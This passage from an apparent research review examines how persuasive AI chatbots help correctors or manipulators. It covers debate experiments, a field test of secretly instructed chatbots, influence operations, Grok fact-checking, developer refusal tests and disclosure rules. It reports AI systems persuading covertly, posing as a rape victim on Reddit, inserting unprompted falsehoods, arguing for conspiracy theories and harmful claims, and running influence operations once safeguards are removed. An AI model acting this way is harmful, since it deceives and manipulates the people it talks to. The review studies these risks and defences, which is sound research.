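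Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who had a consultancy. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. Its final score is also not clearly better than guessing. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people, so the 95 percent margin of error is around ten points each way.

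Results from another group, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with one another, add some support. These participants started near the middle, and their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after reading, although this gain was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. A vote that combined the individual answers, with more weight for confident people, was the most accurate, at 65.3 percent.

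After the debates, judges' confidence was a useful signal of their accuracy. Of those whose confidence in their answer was at least 75 out of 100, 74 percent were right. People who had been less sure beforehand seemed to gain a little more from the debate, but this could easily be chance.

The effect of debate on accuracy varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. If people begin to let an AI assistant weigh competing arguments for them, a rival's chatbot may persuade the assistant to abandon a correct answer.

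### The debater's own position and the order of speaking

In most debate experiments, researchers assign the true answer to one model and the false answer to the other, and they seldom check which answer each model would have given by itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) checked this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, asking each one several times in different words. They kept the 145 on which no model's answer changed with the wording, and treated these stable answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

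All four models won debates more often when they defended the answer they normally gave. But when another AI compared single arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those against a model's usual answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported. When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's usual answer, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side instead.

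This appears to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It would favor correctors wherever a model's training has left it with accurate views, and manipulators who can train a model to hold false ones. But the judge was also a language model and probably shared many of the debaters' views. On a given question, it picked the same side in about 85 percent of debates, whichever models were arguing. A debater defending its usual answer may have won because the judge already agreed with it. Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's views probably played a large part. The study used questions with no right answers and had no human listeners, so it cannot show that people find a sincere chatbot more convincing.

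The researchers also found that when the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. The second speaker gets the final reply, which the first cannot answer. To avoid this, the researchers also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time, and they used only this format with people in 2026. It is unknown whether human judges favor the second chatbot as strongly, but a public debate in which one side always replies last would not be a fair test of the arguments.

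### What a debate supplies

A debate gives both sides equal time. With a limit of 100 words a turn, neither model can overwhelm the other with dozens of claims, so a manipulator gains little from being able to invent unlimited claims. In ordinary chatbot conversations, each side can write as much as the user will read.

A debate also gives both sides the same listener, whereas people outside an experiment may talk only to the manipulator. Debaters can rebut each other's exact words immediately, while someone correcting false claims outside a debate usually has to rely on the listener's memory of a private conversation.

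Finally, a debate gives people a reason to judge well, because their task is to decide which answer is correct and they know that one of the two advisers must be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a worrying news story may not know that it favors a side, and may want reassurance rather than an argument. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for a discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or presented both sides. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions most in the discussion that followed, but they tended to trust the chatbot less. If people avoid chatbots they distrust, few may choose to talk to one that opposes their views.

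A platform could create some of these conditions, for instance by showing an opposing reply beside any persuasive answer, but users would still have to read both.

### One person and two opposed chatbots

In the COVID-19 debates, judges could talk with two opposed chatbots at once, putting questions to either side. The 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science included a looser version. After reading a debate, about 105 people each joined a text discussion with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, told to defend opposite statements. Accuracy was 50.5 percent at the start, 54.3 percent after the debate and 57.1 percent after the discussion. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the sample may have been too small to detect a useful improvement.

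*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment with 480 people in Japan, also placed two chatbots in a conversation with one person. One chatbot tried to persuade, and the other had instructions to counter what the persuader had just said. The researchers were studying whether people conform when a chatbot appears to be won over, so the second chatbot was not a true rival. Manipulators could use a similar setup, staging a debate between two chatbots they control and having the opponent give way.

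No published experiment appears to have given the same people separate persuasive conversations with two opposed chatbots and varied which came first. Yet this is how most people would meet both sides, in different apps on different days. A direct test of cancelling out would need six groups, all answering the same factual question:

- two unrelated chats, as a control;
- a corrector and an unrelated chat;
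- a manipulator and an unrelated chat;
- a corrector followed by a manipulator;
- a manipulator followed by a corrector;
- both in a single conversation.

Researchers would measure belief before, between and after the conversations, and compare each group's total shift with the control group's. Counting movement toward the truth as positive, the quantity of interest is

**extra effect = shift from hearing both − (shift from corrector alone + shift from manipulator alone)**

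If the corrector alone moves people +12 points, the manipulator alone moves them −12, and both together leave them where they started, the two effects cancel out and the extra effect is zero. A positive extra effect would mean that competition itself favors the truth, as it seemed to in the COVID-19 debates. Comparing the two orders would show how much it helps to speak last, and leaving a week between conversations in part of the experiment would show whether that advantage depends on timing.

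The test would need many participants, because the extra effect is calculated from the averages of four groups and so combines their random errors. If final ratings varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an extra effect of three points would require about 1,400 people per group, or 8,400 across all six groups, about a ninth of the number in the 2025 British experiments.

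Researchers should also ask people how sure they are and whether they think anyone knows the answer, because two opposing conversations could make people more doubtful without changing the average rating. Researchers would have to correct the falsehood immediately for the group that hears the manipulator last, which would again prevent them from measuring how long people go on believing it. They could delay the correction by a week or so if they used harmless questions like those in the quiz experiments, but they would then be testing beliefs that people hardly care about.

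## Field experiments and observed use: who gets a hearing

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience, so the persuader never had to find one. Outside a study, people mostly use chatbots for other things. One large field experiment has measured how much AI persuasion achieves under those conditions, and records of public use show how each side finds an audience.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

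Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it in the summer of 2026. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks the chatbot had no instructions to argue about the subject of the main experiment, so that people could get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups:

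- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot;
- 1,422 people got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening;
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

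| Result | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a 100-point scale | about 1.2 points | about 12 points |
| Change in the share of people on the argued side of a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

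The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument. It persuaded people about as much as the conversations in many earlier experiments did, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The hidden argument's effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no detectable effect in any week and no sign of one building.

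### Why the hidden argument did so little

The models could be much more persuasive than this. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations when DeepSeek argued and 0.82 when Claude did. In the third week of the initial period, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. People whose chatbot had instructions to present social media favorably were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about it afterward than people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later.

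One difficulty was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the treatment group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and topic suggestions to every participant's home page, which raised that share to 60 percent by the end of the study. Most political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to mention them, since economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

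But this explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

which is five times the actual effect. Kalla and colleagues estimate that people who heard the hidden argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

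The hidden argument was much shorter: the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared during a discussion of something else. Some of its effect had probably also faded, because a passing remark could be weeks old by the final survey, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, still well under half the effect of the open conversation. This group was not randomly chosen.

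Hearing the argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for it heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the bottom third, and they were no more persuaded. But this is a weak test, because one extra remark would hardly have produced a visible difference.

People with the secretly instructed chatbot were more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. People with the instructed chatbot did not use it any less during the eight weeks, but the weekly payment may have kept them from leaving.

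The experiment can't show whether truth has an advantage, because basic income has no correct answer. It does show that a manipulator who has to stay hidden loses about nine tenths of the effect of an open conversation. A corrector can usually be open, and in the conspiracy experiments admitting the aim preserved most of the effect. But people then have to agree to the conversation. A corrector who slipped corrections into unrelated chats would presumably do as badly as a hidden manipulator.

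A determined company might achieve more than this experiment did, because the instructions were deliberately mild and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. But they picked an issue on which views should be easy to move, and paid people to keep using the chatbot. They canceled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

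### The cost of starting a conversation

In August 2026 the journal *Science* published a feature on AI persuasion, and commentators repeated its report that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, concludes that most people can't be bothered. The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, in which Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised on Meta's social networks, offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two.

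The result is therefore a response rate to an advertisement. People scroll past most advertisements, and many who ignored this one might have talked politics with a chatbot they already used. The rate could also be higher than a political campaign would get, since people tend to respond more readily to a university.

Even so, the figure shows how little a persuasive chatbot achieves if it has to recruit its own audience. Suppose that 0.9 percent of the people contacted have a conversation, and that each of them shifts by 12 points. The average shift among everyone contacted is

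0.009 × 12 ≈ 0.1 points

A campaign that contacted a million people would have about 9,000 conversations. It would need about 8 percent of them to talk, roughly nine times as many, to move the average by a full point. The calculation also generously assumes that people who send a couple of messages move as far as paid participants who talk for ten minutes.

The hidden argument's 1.2-point effect seems less trivial beside this figure. It is about ten times the 0.1 points in the example, and it averages over everyone assigned to that chatbot, including people who never heard about basic income. A persuader who controls a chatbot that people already use can shift average opinion more with brief remarks than an outsider can with excellent conversations that few people accept. Correctors and manipulators would both have this advantage if they controlled a popular chatbot.

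Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading each voter. They divided the cost of a conversation by the share of people they assumed it would persuade. They set that share at 5 percent, the effect that remained about a month later in one of their experiments.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
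| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Almost all the cost of a conversation goes on finding the person. Generating the chatbot's side of it costs about five cents.

AI dialogue may be cheaper than ordinary advertising or several times more expensive, depending on how much of an ad's effect survives outside an experiment. People in the researchers' experiments had to watch the video, so it would work less well in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive, and the median answer was 14 percent. For their comparison, they used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. If the video kept 14 percent, it would persuade 0.7 percent of viewers, and each persuaded voter would cost about $7,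 far less than with a chatbot.

It is also hard to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Under the same assumptions, showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The response rate was even lower in the field experiment, where researchers emailed 4.97 million voters and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

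### The dispute over real-world influence

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future "for good and ill". On this view, getting attention is a problem both for the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories and for those that talked people into them.

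In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds almost none. Some campaigns had chatbots text voters. One reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted.

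Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90 percent of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. However, advertisements aren't conversations, and a polling error of that size could hide any effect they had. The reply rate is more informative because it measures whether people respond at all, which laboratory experiments don't test.

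Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion more tentatively. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) accepts that AI beat expert humans in experiments but gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have elsewhere. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an average person's and an average professional's. This includes the ability to build relationships and shape what a whole community believes, which a ten-minute chat does not test.

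Linch also describes a study that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts post in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 percent of the forum's users, partly by lying about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. The AI persuaded people who had not joined an experiment, but the accounts didn't have to win their attention because people on the forum ask for counterarguments. An honest corrector could use the same forum but couldn't invent life stories.

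The main reply to the skeptics is that people increasingly start these conversations themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. Of those users, 42 percent, or about one in five of all adults, said they searched for information with them. Nobody has to pay $3 to bring in a person who already asks their usual chatbot about a vaccine or a candidate.

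Political questions are still a small share of what people ask. Kalla and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01 percent. Broader political and social subjects made up 5.75 percent. Even small shares could amount to many conversations. If Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a number chosen only for illustration, about half a million would concern elections.

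A chatbot could also bring up politics itself. In Science News, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favorite. The field experiment tested a subtler form of this and found little effect. The skeptics therefore have the better case on hidden persuasion. Their case is weaker when users ask about an issue themselves, because the chatbot then doesn't need to find an opening and the user may want a long answer.

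### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda might be expected to use persuasive chatbots early, because they have money and little reluctance to lie. Tadepalli points out that when OpenAI first reported on influence operations using ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some generated replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

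That description is now out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation, which it rated 5, and an Iranian one, which it rated 4. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes these as the first influence campaigns that the company had reported as high-impact.

The Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These hires produced much of the center's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

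Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, likewise describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. Those reports are also a source of information about the operation's success, but the operatives had a reason to exaggerate it to their bosses.

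The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The group also used AI to write many social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* treats the planted articles and the mass comments as separate activities. The difference in their results fits Simon's argument, because the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, while the comments had no existing audience.

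OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a similar case, in which accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says the groups behind such campaigns typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models.

None of these operations seems to have relied on long one-to-one conversations, so their ratings are weak evidence about persuasive AI dialogue. The operations do show that manipulators with large resources currently choose to reach an existing audience through a newspaper or a respectable-looking institute, and use AI to reduce the work. They could add conversations later, for example through a chatbot on a fake institute's website.

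The record is also incomplete. OpenAI can report only operations that use its models and that it detects. A group running an open model on its own computers would leave no trace in OpenAI's records. A persuasive chatbot that talks to people privately is harder for outsiders to find than an article published under a false name.

### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

The best-documented public use of AI to correct false claims is on the social network X. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok, the chatbot built into X, and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually replies publicly within seconds. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account.

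Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English to the two bots between February and September 2025, a figure cited in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Wack and Warren's own sample covers a tenth of the replies to posts in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true". It contains 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 8,000 a day.

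The bots' accuracy is hard to summarize in one number. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). The 57.9 percent figure measures agreement, not accuracy, because there was no agreed list of right answers.

Wack and Warren compared Grok with Perplexity's search model on a larger sample. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. The two models may share some mistakes, and users would often have trouble catching them because only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

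Chatbots cover far more posts than volunteer fact-checkers do. X's Community Notes system lets users write notes about misleading posts and displays those that enough other contributors rate helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3 percent had a displayed note. The chatbot Grok answered 30,390 questions about the same 29,294 posts, which is about 30 times the number of posts with a displayed note.

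In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok from its first months on X in 2025. Only 17.8 percent asked it to verify something, and 76.8 percent of users called on it just once. Its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. A false post with a million views can therefore have an accurate correction beneath it that hardly any of its readers see.

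The requests also show that correcting beliefs involves confirming true claims as well as refuting false ones. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent true. People who doubt a true claim need confirmation, which Community Notes cannot supply because X's rules prevent a note from appearing under a post it calls accurate. Confirmation may also be easier to offer, since Wack and Warren mention a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a correction that confirmed something than with one that refuted it.

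Neither study asked users what they believed before and after, so it isn't known how often these answers change anyone's mind. Some users were not looking for an answer. An AI classifier in Wack and Warren's study labeled 24 percent of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question, and some people tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post. A single exchange is also much shorter than the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, although the single tailored message in *Just the Facts* kept most of the effect.

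Someone who controlled the same bot could also use it to manipulate people. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Kalla and colleagues mention this as an example of why people worry about hidden persuasion. The falsehoods were so blatant that users noticed at once, but they reached the same audience that had formed to ask Grok for facts.

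### Which side finds listeners more easily

A corrector has to find people who are willing to hear that they may be wrong. People who tag Grok under a post or ask a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe have volunteered for this. They are often unsure, which makes them easy to help but also easy to mislead. Correctors can wait for doubtful people to ask, but they need another way to reach convinced believers, who have less reason to ask. Correctors might work through an institution that people already visit, such as a clinic that could offer a chatbot to parents in its waiting room.

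A manipulator can target people who already lean toward a falsehood and reinforce what they suspect. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants rated an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory more favorably than one that argued against it. In the field experiment, where the chatbot argued against each person's own view, users became slightly less willing to return. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that agreed with its users, but one would probably have kept them more easily. This matters most over repeated conversations, because a chatbot that people enjoy can keep renewing a shift in views that would otherwise fade over months.

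But persuaders also have less to gain from a receptive audience, because people who already believe most of a falsehood can't be persuaded much further. Agreeing with people's suspicions may keep their attention without changing many minds, although it could still harden their beliefs or encourage them to act on those beliefs.

To reach anyone else, a manipulator has to either hide the argument inside an ordinary chatbot or attract people with something they want, such as news, company or advice, while concealing the purpose. Hiding the argument requires control over the chatbot's instructions, and it made the argument much weaker in the field experiment. The Russian and Iranian operations used institutes and journalists to attract people. A manipulator with a popular chatbot would not need them, and could argue at length whenever users raised the subject.

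So far, chatbots have a larger documented audience for correcting claims than for covert deception. People have sent AI accounts more than a million requests to check claims, and nobody has documented a covert operation that held deceptive conversations on a comparable scale. This comparison favors the defense because public requests are easy to count, while deceptive conversations are meant to stay hidden. The number of requests also doesn't show how many beliefs Grok's answers have corrected, which nobody has measured.

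## Developers' rules and disclosure as influences on the balance

In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the model to be accurate made its promotion of conspiracy theories much weaker, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. Because the listeners hadn't changed, these results support the view that the balance depends less on human psychology than on the companies that build AI models and the people who deploy them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the finding that inaccurate claims mostly went unnoticed. If audiences can't screen out such claims, accuracy depends on how people train, instruct and oversee the models.

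Developers' rules could favor correctors, but only if models follow them and manipulators cannot get an equally persuasive model elsewhere. Developers also need a reason to keep a rule that their competitors have dropped, and they have to be right about what is false.

### What developers forbid and what models refuse

Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That rule restrains accurate campaigns as well as deceptive ones. Anthropic forbids deceptive political campaigns, which restrains only manipulators but requires the company to recognize deception. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy when Bernard compared the companies in June.

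Researchers test whether models follow such rules by asking them to argue for harmful or false claims. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. They gave models 600 statements to argue for, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. A second model played someone who disagreed, and a third judged whether each reply attempted to persuade. Because no human heard the arguments, the researchers could include subjects too dangerous for an experiment with human participants.

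Only four of the ten models compared refused to argue for some of the conspiracy theories. GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated person in 59 of 100 cases involving serious harm, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safeguards seem to have blocked practical help more reliably than persuasion.

The research group FAR.AI shared these results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions of the companies' models then made far fewer harmful attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements. But Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all of them, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so 35 percent of the time.

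Conspiracy theories are more relevant to the balance than these extreme cases. On that topic, even the two cautious models refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time, so a manipulator would usually have got an argument from them.

In one task in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) asked 15 models to write paragraphs supporting false answers to 120 factual questions. Refusal rates ranged from 12 percent for EXAONE 4.0.1, a model from the Korean company LG, to 84 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models tended to refuse more often.

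Many models avoided supporting false claims without openly refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to support. When it did support the claim, it convinced a simulated listener 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent across the models. It may have supported mainly the more plausible claims, which would make it look more persuasive than it is.

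A model's usefulness to a manipulator depends on both its willingness to argue for false claims and its ability to persuade. GPT-5.6 Sol supported about 36 percent of the false claims and succeeded 91 percent of the time when it did, for an overall success rate of roughly 33 percent. A model that declined only 12 percent of the time and succeeded at the median rate of 63 percent would have an overall rate of 55 percent, making it more useful to the manipulator despite being less persuasive. These figures come from an AI listener, and people may respond differently.

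Other tests give very different refusal rates. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate, at 2.4 percent, and eight models never refused. But the study counted only explicit refusals, and by that measure GPT-5.6 Sol would also have looked almost fully compliant in the other test.

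Developers' own tests are more favorable. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 test requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In longer simulated conversations about running an influence operation, it responded appropriately 94 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such operations by themselves. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, which suggests that the models had much of the necessary ability and that the protection came from the safeguards.

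A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But refusals and monitoring can't easily stop a falsehood that nobody recognizes as false, such as a new rumor about a local clinic.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

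Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. In late July, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that said it represented a campaign. It argued for one of 60 policy stances, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive about them in the 2025 British experiments. All participants talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to hide its aim, but they received different information about it.

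| What participants were told | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| That they were talking to an AI, that it would try to change their opinion, and what its instructions were | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 percent of them in every group knew their partner was a chatbot.

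Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade cut its persuasive effect by about half. The effect was 6.8 points smaller than in the group that saw only the AI label (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was smaller on all 60 issues. People who knew the chatbot's purpose thought of more counterarguments and found it more manipulative. They did not leave the conversation sooner, but they had to complete two rounds, whereas people contacted by a real campaign could ignore it.

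A chatbot that corrects people openly might lose less than half of its effect, because the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, which an honest persuader would not give. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that announced its aim kept most of its effect on conspiracy beliefs. That experiment concerned factual beliefs rather than views on policy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

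Disclosure rules have a more serious problem, which is that honest persuaders are more likely to obey them. A health agency would publish its chatbot's purpose, while a covert operator could leave it out or invent a harmless one. Suppose a corrector and a manipulator each reach 10 percent of a population and would each move people 12.6 points. If only the corrector discloses its intent and the effect falls to 6.3 points, the net shift toward the falsehood is

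(0.10 × 12.6) − (0.10 × 6.3) = 0.63 points

The net shift would be zero without the rule, or if both sides obeyed it. Obeying it may also harm the honest side's reputation, while an anonymous manipulator has less reputation to lose. Participants who saw the chatbot's intent judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognize that disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, and argue that the rules should be binding and open to audit. A company that hosts a model could check a disclosure against the instructions its customer has given the chatbot. Enforcement could then help correctors, because a platform can remove an account for hiding its purpose without deciding whether its claims are true. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, notes that platforms and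 AI companies increasingly treat undisclosed automation as high-risk. Undisclosed automation is hard to detect, however, especially in private conversations.

The disclosure experiment also did not establish whether a warning weakens false arguments more than true ones, because most of its policy questions had no correct answer. If a warning makes people distrust everything the chatbot says, it protects people who were already right but also makes it harder to correct those who were wrong.

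### Models outside a developer's control

The main objection to relying on developers is that a manipulator can use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove safeguards from these models much more easily than from closed ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Not everyone who uses these modified models intends harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using them and classified 25 percent as explicitly malicious.

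Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or see what people do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this, although it comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models. The framework argues that other controls remain. The largest models need a lot of computing power, so many users depend on a hosting company, which can verify its customers and monitor use. Developers can also release a model in stages, as Z.AI did when it let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

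The point about computing power is less reassuring for persuasion than for some other harms, because small models can persuade well. In the 2025 British experiments, the improved version of the small Llama model moved opinions by about nine points, and the newer GPT-4o moved them by about 12.5. Restricting a manipulator to the small model would therefore have reduced the effect by only about 28 percent.

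Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable safeguards, because users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. Developers can filter out material on biological weapons, but this method would be hard to apply to persuasion, because a model that can explain clearly why a vaccine is safe has already learned most of the skills needed to argue that it isn't.

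Limiting a manipulator's reach is more promising. A manipulator with a private model still has to find people to talk to, which costs far more than generating the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messaging services and social networks can require users to prove who they are. But these checks don't cover a website or platform that the manipulator owns.

Open-weight models also help correctors. A clinic can run one without sending patients' questions to an outside company, and a local group can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Restricting these models would therefore hinder the defense too, particularly if manipulators kept using copies they had already downloaded.

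### How equal access could empower suppliers

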